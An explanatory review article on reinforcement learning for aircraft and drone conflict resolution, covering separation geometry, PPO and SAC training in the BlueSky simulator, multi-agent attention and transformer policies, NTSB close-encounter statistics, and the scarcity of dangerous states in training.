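# Reinforcement learning for aircraft conflict resolution: from simulator training to real traffic encounters

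## Aircraft separation, reinforcement learning and the rarity of close encounters

Aircraft conflict resolution means changing the course, speed or altitude of aircraft whose current paths would bring them too close together. Air traffic controllers do most of this work, and onboard equipment gives pilots a last warning if it goes wrong. A growing body of research explores using reinforcement learning (RL) for part of the task. RL is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting, observing the results and collecting a numerical reward. One motive for this research is the expected growth in drones. In *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) argue that drone traffic over cities may become too dense for human controllers to handle.

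An agent cannot safely learn by trial and error among real aircraft, so it learns in a simulator. Dangerous encounters are rare, and the agent may meet few of them unless the simulation is set up to produce more. The simulated aircraft, sensors and pilots also differ from the real ones. It is unclear whether the agent's policy, the rule it has learned for choosing actions, can be trusted in encounters it has hardly seen.

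### Who keeps aircraft apart, and when

Three layers of protection keep aircraft apart, and they differ mainly in how far ahead of a possible conflict they act. The earliest is planning, often done hours ahead. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) describes air traffic flow management as balancing demand against capacity, with rerouting when weather or an emergency disrupts the plan. Route design is also part of this layer, since a well-placed route can keep two streams of traffic from meeting.

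Once the aircraft are flying, controllers take over. They look some minutes ahead and issue headings, speeds and altitudes to keep aircraft apart. This is called tactical separation. In good visibility, a controller may pass part of the job to a pilot who reports the other aircraft in sight and agrees to stay clear of it (visual separation). Most RL work on conflict resolution addresses tactical separation, the middle layer.

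The last layer is on board and works in the final minute or less. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of ground controllers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes the system in detail. A traffic advisory helps the crew find the other aircraft by eye. If the danger grows, TCAS II, the version on large airliners, issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend", but never commands a turn. It coordinates the advisory with the other aircraft if that one has the same equipment. Its successor, ACAS X, derives its advice from probabilistic models.

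TCAS can issue an alert even when the controller's plan is safe. Suppose a controller clears one aircraft to climb and level off 1,000 feet below another. A rapid climb can set off a resolution advisory in the upper aircraft, because TCAS reacts to the vertical speed. Pilots and controllers often regard such alerts as a nuisance.

### Conflicts, losses of separation and the closest point of approach

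The separation minimum is the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft, set both horizontally and vertically. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical minimums at the same time, so one aircraft can pass directly over another without a loss if it is high enough. The minimums vary with the airspace. En-route radar control commonly uses 5 nautical miles (NM) and 1,000 feet, while Groot and colleagues used 50 metres and one altitude layer of 50 feet for their simulated drones.

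A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that the aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. Most conflicts are resolved before separation is lost because someone intervenes. A near mid-air collision is far closer than an ordinary loss of separation, typically a few hundred feet or less, and studies of collision avoidance use it as their failure event. News coverage tends to blur the terms. Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* uses "near-miss" for an event officially termed a loss of separation. In that event, in May 2025, a military helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles laterally and 200 feet vertically.

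Predicting a conflict takes a little geometry. Call the aircraft whose decisions are under study the ownship and the other one the intruder. Let r be the intruder's position relative to the ownship, and v its velocity relative to the ownship. If neither aircraft changes course or speed, the relative position after a time t is r + vt. The square of the distance is then |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|², a parabola in t, and setting its derivative to zero gives the time and distance of the closest point of approach:

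t = −(r·v) / |v|²

d = |r + vt|

If an intruder is 10 NM ahead and 2 NM to the left, with a relative velocity of (−480, 0) knots, then r = (10, 2), r·v is −4,800 and |v|² is 230,400. This gives t = 1/48 of an hour, or 75 seconds. The relative position is then (0, 2), so d is 2 NM. A negative t would mean that the aircraft had already passed their closest point.

This pair will come within the 5 NM horizontal minimum, but a conflict also depends on their vertical separation. Groot and colleagues compute a time window for each part of the minimum and declare a conflict if the two overlap. The horizontal window extends √(5² − d²)/|v| on either side of the time of closest approach. Here that is about 34 seconds, so the window runs from 41 to 109 seconds from now. Suppose the intruder is 1,500 feet above and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It will be within 1,000 feet vertically from 20 to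 100 seconds from now, so the windows overlap. If it had started 4,000 feet above, the vertical window would open only after 120 seconds, when the horizontal one had already closed, and there would be no conflict.

The same calculation shows that a turn or a change of speed can move the closest point outside the horizontal minimum, and that a change of vertical speed can stop the two windows from overlapping. Geometric resolution methods calculate such a change directly, without training, using a formula that an engineer can check. But the prediction assumes that every aircraft keeps flying straight, so it fails when the intruder is about to turn, unless the method is also given the intruder's plan.

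As traffic gets denser, fewer single manoeuvres can resolve every conflict at once, and some situations need a sequence of manoeuvres. Groot and colleagues think RL could help here because an agent can learn to value a manoeuvre for what it makes possible later, whereas the analytical methods consider only one action ahead.

### The decision process and its vocabulary

RL researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. Razzaghi and colleagues write it as five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the traffic got there. For an aircraft, the state might contain its own speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of its neighbours. An action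 might be a turn of ten degrees.

The policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are rewards, not the position r above. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count in the current decision. A penalty of −1 for a loss of separation twenty steps ahead counts as −0.82 with γ = 0.99, but only −0.12 with γ = 0.9.

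The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. In most of this research, the agent is not given the transition probabilities and must estimate values from the steps it has taken, so its estimates are poor for states it rarely visits.

Because value is an average, the best policy for a given reward may still accept some losses of separation. For example, a short cut might add 0.01 to the reward and raise the chance of a loss by one in a thousand. If the penalty for a loss is 1, the expected penalty is only 0.001, so an agent that maximises its return will take the short cut. A designer can raise the penalty, but a very high one may lead the agent to make long detours around harmless traffic.

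### Two ways of learning: PPO and SAC

One of the two algorithms that recur in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The agent runs a batch of simulated steps with its current policy, uses the batch to adjust the policy, then discards the batch and collects a new one. PPO keeps each adjustment small because a large change can ruin a working policy.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores each step in a replay buffer and samples from the buffer for its updates, including steps collected under older versions of the policy. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the running estimate of value. SAC also adds a bonus for varied behaviour (an entropy term), which keeps the agent exploring.

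The difference matters for rare events. A PPO agent uses a near loss of separation in one round of updates and then discards it, while a SAC agent can sample the same event from its buffer repeatedly. This makes better use of the event, but replaying one encounter does not replace experience of many different encounters. The event may also seldom be sampled if the buffer is full of uneventful cruising.

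In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and two other algorithms on seven air traffic tasks for two million time steps each. No algorithm performed best on every task. PPO often did worse than the others, which they attribute to its less efficient use of samples, and they say two million steps may have been too few for it. They also note that its updates need less computation, which makes it attractive when simulated experience is quick to generate. They left nearly all settings at their defaults, so the comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm would perform best after careful tuning.

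### What BlueSky and BlueSky-Gym simulate

BlueSky is an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. It simulates both conventional aircraft and drones, and it runs faster than real time, which RL needs because an agent may have to fly for millions of steps. BlueSky-Gym turns the simulator into a set of ready-made training tasks that use Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for RL. It is meant to make results comparable. In presenting it, Groot and colleagues complain that research groups tend to build their own simulators and scenarios, often without publishing the code, so nobody can check one result against another.

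The first release has seven tasks, including descending to a runway and merging with other traffic before landing. In the horizontal conflict task, the agent steers towards a destination by changing its heading, while the other aircraft start on courses that conflict with its own. The agent observes three numbers, plus five for each other aircraft. A sector task adds speed control and places the traffic at random in crowded airspace, where a manoeuvre that solves one conflict can easily create another.

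Training simulations deliberately leave out much of real traffic, because agents learn simple tasks quickly. Only one aircraft learns, and the others follow fixed logic. The agent sets heading, speed or vertical speed directly, without radioing a pilot who might mishear or take several seconds to respond. The physics may also be simplified. In their traffic-density experiments with BlueSky, Groot and colleagues gave every aircraft the same point-mass model, which treats the aircraft as a single moving point. They based the model on a small commercial drone and set its descent speed equal to its climb speed, so that one policy could handle both climbing and descending.

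BlueSky-Gym generates each scenario at random within set limits, such as the number of aircraft or the size of the airspace. This stops an agent from memorising a successful sequence of moves, so Groot and colleagues conclude that good scores reflect a properly trained policy. Their conclusion seems right for traffic from the same generator, but it does not follow for traffic outside those limits, which may well include real encounters.

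### How often aircraft really come close

In a simulator the designer can start every flight with a conflict. How far this departs from real traffic can be seen at one airport, Ronald Reagan Washington National. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided on the approach to one of its runways, and all 67 people on board the two aircraft died. Five weeks later the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025) gave a count of earlier close encounters there between commercial airplanes and helicopters. It covers October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial departures and arrivals. The final report of 2026 repeats the count and adds an intermediate category. Dividing the events by the operations gives these rates:

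| Lateral distance | Vertical distance | Events | Share of operations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 NM | under 400 ft | 15,214 | 1.6% | 62 |
| under 600 ft | under 400 ft | 210 | 0.022% | 4,500 |
| under 1,500 ft | under 200 ft | 85 | 0.009% | 11,100 |

The final report gives 0.004% for the last row, which does not match its own counts. Nearly all the events happened during arrival.

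The top row counts close encounters in radar data, not losses of separation. As the NTSB notes, the data leave out operational context such as visual separation, so the table includes helicopter pilots who saw the jet and passed safely behind it as well as those who never saw it. The count also omits encounters between two airplanes. Rates at other airports will differ because this location is unusual. A helicopter flying at the permitted 200 feet along the river's eastern shore had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airplane on the normal approach to runway 33.

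Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that close encounters have no standard definition and that early and later estimates for the airport conflicted. A second data system, which used different thresholds and covered a longer period, found 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 within 500 feet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, create an objective definition and a public database.

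TCAS resolution advisories are another measure of how often close encounters occur, but an imperfect one. Across the United States there were 21.7 per 10,000 flights, or about one in every 460 flights. The rate near Reagan National, where the collision happened, was lower, at 13.9. That ranked the airport 114th of 257, so the measure would not have singled it out. Part of the reason is that TCAS, to prevent nuisance alerts, issues no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below about 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 300 feet.

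The counts are imperfect, but they give a sense of scale. The BlueSky-Gym trials ran for two million time steps. If a simulated flight took 100 steps, that would be 20,000 flights, and at the rate in the table's last row, fewer than two of them would contain an encounter of that kind. Designers can fill the simulator with conflicts, but they can't do this in the real traffic where a policy must eventually be tested. A busy airport had 85 of the last row's encounters in 39 months. Even if a policy handled all 85 without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3.5% per encounter at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the encounters were independent and typical of future ones.

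## Training many aircraft at once in a simulated en-route sector

In the BlueSky-Gym tasks only one aircraft learns, but a policy in regular use would probably run on many aircraft at once, each reacting to the others. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained agents for this case in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*. They simulated an en-route sector, a block of airspace that airliners cross under one team of controllers, and made every aircraft in it a learning agent. The simulation has no central controller, so each aircraft chooses its own speed, using a policy shared by all of them. Later researchers still build on the design of this system, called D2MAV-A, or use it as a baseline.

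### Why many learners are harder to train than one

The transition probabilities of a Markov decision process are fixed, but for an agent whose neighbours are also learning, they keep changing. Suppose two aircraft are approaching a crossing, and the first has learned to slow down because the second usually keeps its speed. If the second then learns to slow down too, they will again reach the crossing together, and what the first learned from earlier flights will be wrong even though the simulator's physics hasn't changed. The first may respond by learning to keep its speed, but if the second learns the same thing at the same time, the conflict will return.

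Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, explain that independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment, often fails because the other agents' behaviour changes as they learn. Their system and its 2020 successor instead use centralised learning with decentralised execution. One neural network learns from the experience of all the aircraft, and in flight each aircraft applies that network to its own observations. All the aircraft therefore change policy at the same moment and keep the same policy until the next update. PPO keeps each update small. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the traffic around an agent still behaves a little differently after every update.

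Aircraft that share a policy can still act differently because each one is in a different position. The policy also gives a probability for each action instead of a single action, so even two aircraft at equal distances from a crossing can make different choices. Brittain and Wei consider this an advantage when the other agents' actions are uncertain.

### Fixed routes and a decision every 12 seconds

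Brittain and colleagues built three sectors in BlueSky, called A, B and C, with different arrangements of crossing routes. All the aircraft are Airbus A320s, and none may leave its route. A new aircraft enters each route at random intervals of three to six minutes, until 30 have entered the sector. An aircraft cruising at 450 knots flies more than 22 NM in three minutes, so aircraft on the same route start well apart and much of the difficulty lies at the crossings.

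Every 12 seconds, each agent chooses to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, within the A320's speed limits. Brittain and colleagues chose this interval to limit the number of instructions and found it short enough to prevent losses of separation. An aircraft at 450 knots covers 1.5 NM between decisions, half the separation minimum of 3 NM used in these tests. It cannot stop and wait at a crossing, so the agent has to start adjusting its speed long before the aircraft gets there.

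The agent observes its own aircraft's distance left to fly, speed, acceleration and route label, along with the separation minimum. For each intruder, it observes the same four properties, plus the distance between the two aircraft and each aircraft's distance from the point where their routes cross. It observes neither altitude nor heading. It hardly needs heading on a fixed route, since the route label and the distance left to fly already give the position.

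A hand-written rule removes irrelevant intruders from the agent's observations, keeping only those on the same route and those on a conflicting route that have not yet reached the crossing. Brittain and Wei had found such a rule critical for their earlier system to learn at all. The rule works as long as every aircraft keeps to its route. The agents also receive every aircraft's exact position, on the assumption that each aircraft broadcasts it by ADS-B, as many real aircraft do.

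### Attention over a changing number of neighbours

An ordinary neural network needs an input of fixed length, but the number of intruders changes as aircraft enter and leave. Brittain and Wei's 2019 system therefore included only a fixed number of the closest aircraft. The designer had to choose that number, and the agent could not observe the other aircraft. Distance is also an unreliable guide to importance, because a nearby intruder that will clear the crossing early may matter less than a distant one due there at the same time as the ownship.

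A later version fed all the intruders, one after another, into a recurrent network known as an LSTM, which condenses a sequence into a summary of fixed length. The last aircraft in the sequence influenced the summary most, so the designer now had to choose an order. The 2020 system uses an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each intruder. First, one layer of the network turns the ownship's observations into a vector s and those of each intruder i into a vector hᵢ. The attention network then computes:

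scoreᵢ = sᵀW₁hᵢ

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

c = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

a = tanh(W₂c)

The network learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ in training. The score is high when an intruder matters to the ownship in its current state. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the third takes the weighted average of the intruders' vectors. The result has the same length however many intruders there are. The network transforms this result once more, joins it to the ownship's vector, and passes both to the layers that produce the policy and the value estimate.

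With two intruders scoring 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a third arrives with a score of 0, the weights become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the most important intruder still gets most of the weight. A drawback of averaging is that c carries little information about the number of intruders. Two intruders with identical observations would give the same c as one.

### What each term of the reward teaches

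The reward at each step has a part for separation and a part for the action:

R = R(separation) + R(action)

R(separation) = −1 if d < 3

R(separation) = −α + δd if 3 ≤ d < 10

R(separation) = 0 if d ≥ 10

R(action) = 0 for holding speed, −ψ for changing it

Here d is the distance in nautical miles to the closest intruder. The penalty of −1 trains the agent to avoid a loss of separation, which Brittain and colleagues call a conflict. It applies at every step, so a loss that lasts a minute adds up to −5. Only the two aircraft in the pair receive it, so each has a reason to act even if the other could have resolved the situation alone, and aircraft elsewhere in the sector aren't penalized for a mistake they had no part in.

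Without the middle line, the agent would get no warning until separation was already lost. The graded penalty is meant to increase slightly as aircraft get closer, so that an agent can learn from encounters that never become losses, which matters when losses are rare. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a loss ten minutes ahead still counts for about 61% of its full penalty, giving the agent a reason to act early.

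The last term, ψ, penalises each speed change so that the agent learns to make only those that are worthwhile. The penalty is 0.001, so a thousand speed changes add up to the same penalty as one step in loss of separation. Earlier versions of the system had no such penalty and changed speed far more often. The reward does not penalise delay, so an aircraft that has slowed down receives no penalty for staying slow.

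The published constants for the graded penalty do not fit this description. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the middle line gives +0.05 at 3 NM and almost +0.4 just inside 10 NM, so an agent would earn a bonus for keeping a neighbour within 10 NM. With δ = 0.01, the value would be −0.07 at 3 NM and rise to zero at 10 NM, so the printed δ is probably a misprint, though this is unconfirmed.

### What a score of 30 out of 30 measures

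Brittain and colleagues ran 30 copies of BlueSky in parallel and updated the policy after each batch of 30 complete runs. Training for 100,000 runs took three to five hours on one workstation, compared with five to eight days for the earlier versions. They then stopped training and tested the policy on 200 new runs in each sector. The score is the number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the sector without a loss of separation.

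| Method | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (D2MAV-A) | 29.99 | 30 | 30 |
| LSTM, sorted by distance | 29.95 | 29.61 | 29.57 |
| LSTM, sorted by time to the crossing | 29.97 | 29.32 | 29.36 |
| Five closest by distance | 29.88 | 29.93 | 28.76 |
| Five closest by time to the crossing | 29.84 | 29.94 | 28.52 |
| Random speed changes | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |

The attention system had no losses of separation in sectors B and C. In sector A, the mean and standard deviation are consistent with one pair of aircraft coming too close in one of the 200 runs. Neither way of sorting was better in every sector, which supports letting the network learn the weights. The attention system also learned faster. In sector C, it was the only system to reach a perfect average over 150 consecutive training runs.

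It is harder to tell how much of this came from attention, because Brittain and colleagues also changed the reward and collected 30 runs per update, up from five in the earlier systems. All the baselines except the random one were their own earlier learned systems or variants of them. They did not test a geometric method such as the Modified Voltage Potential, which calculates the smallest sufficient change of velocity, or report how many losses would occur if every aircraft held its speed. The table therefore can't show that learning is better than a formula here.

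Two hundred runs are also few for a safety claim. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% of runs at the 95% confidence level. In another test, Brittain and colleagues varied the number of aircraft per run from 10 to 100 and found the same success rate. However, they kept the intervals between arrivals unchanged. They note that these intervals set the density, so a run with 100 aircraft is mostly longer rather than more crowded.

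As in BlueSky-Gym, the test traffic came from the same generator as the training traffic. The routes, aircraft type and pattern of arrivals were the same, every position was exact, and every aircraft ran the same policy and obeyed it. The score does not measure what happens when one of these conditions fails. It also leaves out margins and delay, so an aircraft that passes another at 3.1 NM counts the same as one that never comes near any traffic. Brittain and colleagues suspect that speed changes alone cannot resolve some arrangements of aircraft, and propose that the system alert a controller in those cases. The controller would then receive the hardest encounters, possibly with little time left, and the experiment did not include that handover.

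### From airliners to air taxis

Brittain continued this work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023) simulates air taxis flying between 29 landing sites in New York City. Its system, SACD-A, keeps the attention network but replaces PPO with a version of SAC for a small set of discrete actions. The aircraft can now change altitude as well as speed, moving between five stacked lanes from 400 to 1,600 feet. Each aircraft takes an action every four seconds.

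The reward has the same form, but the −1 penalty now applies only to a near mid-air collision, defined as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The constants make sense this time if the distance is in metres. The graded penalty is then about 0.085 at 500 feet and falls to exactly zero at its outer limit of 3,280 feet, or 1,000 metres, which makes a misprint in the 2020 constants more likely. The penalty for changing altitude is ten times the penalty for changing speed. Every step in the air also carries a small penalty, because an air taxi could otherwise avoid conflicts by hovering.

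SAC's replay buffer has a drawback when many aircraft learn at once, because its older steps show neighbours following older versions of the policy. But SAC can keep training while the simulators run, without waiting for experience from the latest policy. SACD-A trained on 2.36 billion steps, about nine times as many as D2MAV-A in the same number of iterations. Brittain and colleagues credit the extra training for its better results, and the comparison does not show how SAC would do with the same amount of experience.

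They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. SACD-A had a lower risk ratio than D2MAV-A at every fleet size from 100 to 500, even when SACD-A received noisy positions and D2MAV-A received exact ones. When at least 95% of the aircraft carried the policy, SACD-A's risk ratio was 0.05, so one in twenty of the near mid-air collisions would remain. This figure can't be compared with the 2020 scores because those counted losses of separation at 3 NM.

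Before treating the system as ready for use, Brittain and colleagues would add delays, weather and live traffic to the simulator, check that the policy works alongside ACAS X, and search for failures by adaptive stress testing. They suggest using the system in the nearer term to recommend manoeuvres to a human controller.

NASA's more recent work starts from a simpler problem. Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connected a learning agent to NASA's drone simulator, Fe3. Each scenario has only two drones, and only one of them learns, so the agent does not have to deal with changing neighbours. It changes heading by up to 45 degrees and should resolve the conflict at least a minute before the predicted collision. Its reward includes the energy it uses, which the simulator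 calculates from a physical model of the drone.

Yarramreddy and colleagues trained the agent on 150 scenarios, passing through the set 50 times. It resolved a growing share of both these and 100 separate test scenarios, but training had not converged when they stopped. They describe the results as preliminary, a check that the software works. The more detailed simulation may prove useful, but they have not yet shown that it supports a policy for dense traffic.

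### Transfer to routes the policy has not seen

A policy that works on one set of routes may have learned those routes more than how to separate aircraft. D2MAV-A carries this risk because a route label has no useful meaning in another sector. Brittain, Yang and Wei took a policy trained in sector C and continued training it on a random mixture of sectors A, B and C. It reached a perfect average after 908 runs, compared with 37,172 for a network that started from random weights. But the mixture included sector C, and the policy was still learning in the other two sectors, so the experiment gives little evidence of how it would have performed on their routes without further training.

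Aziz and Wei (2026) tested this directly in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*. They removed the route labels and described each intruder only by its position and velocity relative to the ownship, so an encounter has the same description in any sector. They also varied the training runs, each of which had two routes with random endpoints in a circle of 30 NM radius, between 1 and 20 aircraft, and preferred speeds from 60 to 120 knots. The aircraft are again air taxis that can hover, and they can act only by changing speed.

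Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It compares the intruders with each other as well as with the ownship, whereas D2MAV-A compares each intruder only with the ownship. This could help when the best response to one aircraft depends on where another is going. An extra vector built from the ownship's observations collects the results and still works when there are no intruders.

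The reward has three stages. When no conflict is predicted, the agent receives more reward the closer it is to its preferred speed. In a conflict, it receives a penalty that grows as the predicted loss of separation approaches. Once separation is lost, it receives a further penalty for proximity. The penalty for a near mid-air collision is 100.

Aziz and Wei then tested the policy, without retraining, in three new kinds of airspace. The first has three routes that merge, and the second adds a four-way crossing after the merge. Both are structured: traffic follows a fixed network of routes. The third approximates unstructured airspace, using random routes that each bend at a random point. The table compares their best transformer, a single-layer model, with an attention-only network. Each figure is an average per run, and the time in loss of separation is summed over all pairs of aircraft.

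| Airspace | Near mid-air collisions: attention | Near mid-air collisions: transformer | Seconds in loss of separation: attention | Seconds in loss of separation: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 0.081 | 0.005 | 2,191 | 1,016 |
| Merge | 0.005 | 0.001 | 225 | 30 |
| Merge and crossing | 0.010 | 0.000 | 556 | 97 |
| Random routes | 0.012 | 0.003 | 1,486 | 1,569 |

The transformer transferred well to the two structured cases, where its aircraft spent less than a fifth as long in loss of separation as the attention network's. It did much better there than on its own training routes. One likely reason is that every aircraft in these two cases preferred 110 knots, while the training traffic mixed slow and fast aircraft. Aircraft therefore had fewer slower ones to catch up with, which probably made the new routes easier.

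On random routes, the transformer lost its advantage in loss of separation and did slightly worse than the attention network. It averaged 1,569 seconds of lost separation per run, or about 26 minutes, although these runs had at most 10 aircraft. The true difficulty may be greater, because Aziz and Wei ended an aircraft's flight early if it was in loss of separation and could slow to a stop. They attribute the weak result partly to allowing only speed changes, which seems plausible, since two aircraft on badly placed routes may need to turn or climb. The separation minimum of 5 NM is also very large for aircraft this slow. Near mid-air collisions remained rare, so the policy usually kept aircraft from getting dangerously close even when it could not keep them 5 NM apart.

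Larger networks did not help. With a two-layer transformer, aircraft had almost no near mid-air collisions but spent longer in loss of separation in all three new cases. With three layers, near mid-air collisions rose to 0.073 per run in the second structured case, although these aircraft stayed closest to their preferred speeds. Aziz and Wei suggest that the deeper networks may have needed more training, or may have learned to maximize the steady reward for speed instead of avoiding the rarer penalties.

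### Fleets with different policies

In all the multi-aircraft systems so far, every agent shares one policy. Competing companies are unlikely to agree to that. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates two delivery companies, each with ten drones, over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. The drones fly four routes that merge in pairs and then meet at one intersection, and they can avoid conflicts only by changing speed. Each company trains its own attention-based policy with PPO, using only its own fleet's experience.

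The learned policies were compared with a rule-based one that adjusts speed according to the nearest aircraft ahead and behind, including traffic on merging routes. In some tests company A had faster drones with longer sensing range than company B's, and in others both companies had the faster, longer-range drones. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions per run, defined here as two aircraft coming within 100 metres of each other, and the average flight time for each company.

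| Drones | Policies (A + B) | Within a fleet | Between fleets | Flight time, A / B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Rules + rules | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.88 / 7.13 |
| Different | Learned + learned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 7.23 / 8.94 |
| Different | Learned + rules | 0.001 | 0.005 | 6.58 / 7.60 |
| Identical | Rules + rules | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.05 / 5.05 |
| Identical | Learned + learned | 0.04 | 0.26 | 7.42 / 7.54 |
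| Identical | Learned + rules | 0.01 | 0.13 | 5.46 / 5.02 |

Two fleets using learned policies had fewer near mid-air collisions than two fleets using sets of rules, but most of the improvement was within each fleet. With identical drones, near mid-air collisions within a fleet fell from 0.23 to 0.04 per run, while those between fleets fell from 0.30 to 0.26. The route layout contributes to this difference, because drones from different fleets always meet at the merging points. But the pattern also fits what one would expect if agents coordinate well with copies of themselves and less well with another policy that is changing at the same time.

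With both sets of drones, pairing a learned policy with fixed rules was safer than pairing two learned policies, which supports the same conclusion. A rule-based fleet behaves the same way throughout training, so the learning fleet can adapt to stable behavior. Sharifi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the rule-based fleet may simply be easier to fly alongside.

With identical drones, fleets using two learned policies took almost 50% longer than fleets using two rule-based ones. This casts doubt on Sharifi and colleagues' description of the learned policies as more efficient, and the learned fleets may have gained some of their safety by flying slowly. The researchers also conclude that the outcome favours the company with stronger drones. When both policies were learned, Company B's weaker drones took 24% longer than the stronger ones. That gap alone is weak evidence of unfair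 treatment, because the weaker drones would have taken 49% longer over the same distance if both fleets had flown at top speed.

In every pairing, the learned policy was tested with the same fleet it had trained alongside. The results therefore show how two policies adapt to each other over 2,500 training runs, which is easier than handling an unfamiliar policy. A harder test would train the two policies separately, then put them in the same airspace without further learning. This situation could arise in real operations whenever one company updated its software.

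The closest evidence on how these systems handle unfamiliar neighbours comes from the New York simulations, where Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden varied the share of air taxis that used the policy. The rest kept to their planned speeds and altitudes regardless of nearby traffic. SACD-A was clearly safer than D2MAV-A when more than 75% of the aircraft used the policy, but the older D2MAV-A was safer at 75% or below. Brittain and colleagues suggest that D2MAV-A may adapt better to aircraft that do not cooperate. It is also possible that SACD-A, which trained for much longer, had learned to rely more on its neighbours making room.

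## The Delft traffic-density experiment and the shortage of dangerous states in training

Dangerous encounters remain rare in training, however many aircraft learn at once. Few simulated steps are critical states, in which the next action determines whether the aircraft loses separation. In their 2024 study of traffic density, Groot and colleagues tested whether they could address this shortage by filling the training airspace with far more aircraft than the policy will meet in use.

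### How rarely a critical step reaches an update

The Delft agents learned with SAC, and each update used a random batch of 256 steps from the replay buffer. If a share p of the stored steps is critical, a batch contains none of them with probability (1 − p)²⁵⁶. The values of p below are illustrative.

| Critical share p | Average number in a batch | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 97% |
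| 0.001 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 8% |

In the first row, the agent makes about 39 updates for every critical step it draws.

The critic, SAC's estimate of value, learns by reducing its average squared error over the batch. Suppose one step in a thousand has a true value of −1 and the rest have a value of 0. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.001, so training has little left to correct, even though the critic is wrong about the one state that matters. A poor estimate rarely does harm in cruise, where the available actions hardly differ in value, but in a critical state a left turn may be safe while a right turn causes a loss of separation. The agent needs examples of both turns in many geometries to learn which is safe.

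Groot and colleagues treat this as imbalanced data, a familiar problem in machine learning. A program that learns mostly from one kind of example becomes biased towards it, and here most examples are steps in which nothing happens.

### Why a better policy meets less danger

The shortage gets worse as training succeeds. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, note that a good policy rarely or never visits catastrophic states. Agents then tend to forget these states and return to them, even in toy problems. The same network produces the estimates for every state, so updating it on uneventful steps can also change its estimates for dangerous states that were not in the batch. Lipton and colleagues add a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is imminent, and the agent treats this prediction as a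 penalty.

Suppose an early policy loses separation in one encounter out of 100, and a later one in one out of 10,000. Over the same number of encounters, the later policy produces a hundredth as many new failures to learn from. SAC can still learn from the early failures in its replay buffer until newer steps overwrite them, while PPO relies on new failures throughout training.

*Trial without Error* (2017) gives more direct evidence of forgetting. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action that an agent attempted. Later the agent received penalties for such actions instead, but it never stopped attempting them. The researchers removed the randomness from the agent's choices in case random exploration was the cause, but this did not help. The rate of catastrophes fell only when they switched off learning. In the video game Pong, an agent's probability of taking a catastrophic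 action still ranged from one in a billion to 0.3 after it had mastered the game.

A designer can prevent further forgetting by freezing the policy before it goes into use, but must still choose which version to freeze. The average return is a poor guide, because a policy that has just forgotten how to handle a rare danger scores almost as well as before.

### Drones that cross layers of traffic

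Groot and colleagues kept the agent's task small so that they could simulate a lot of traffic. Their drones fly in a disc of airspace 3 km in radius and 800 feet high, divided into 16 layers of 50 feet each. Each layer is only for drones heading within a particular 45-degree range, so the 16 layers cover every direction twice. The upper eight are for long flights and the lower eight for short ones. Drones in the same layer fly in similar directions and rarely conflict, but a drone that changes altitude has to cross traffic flying in other directions.

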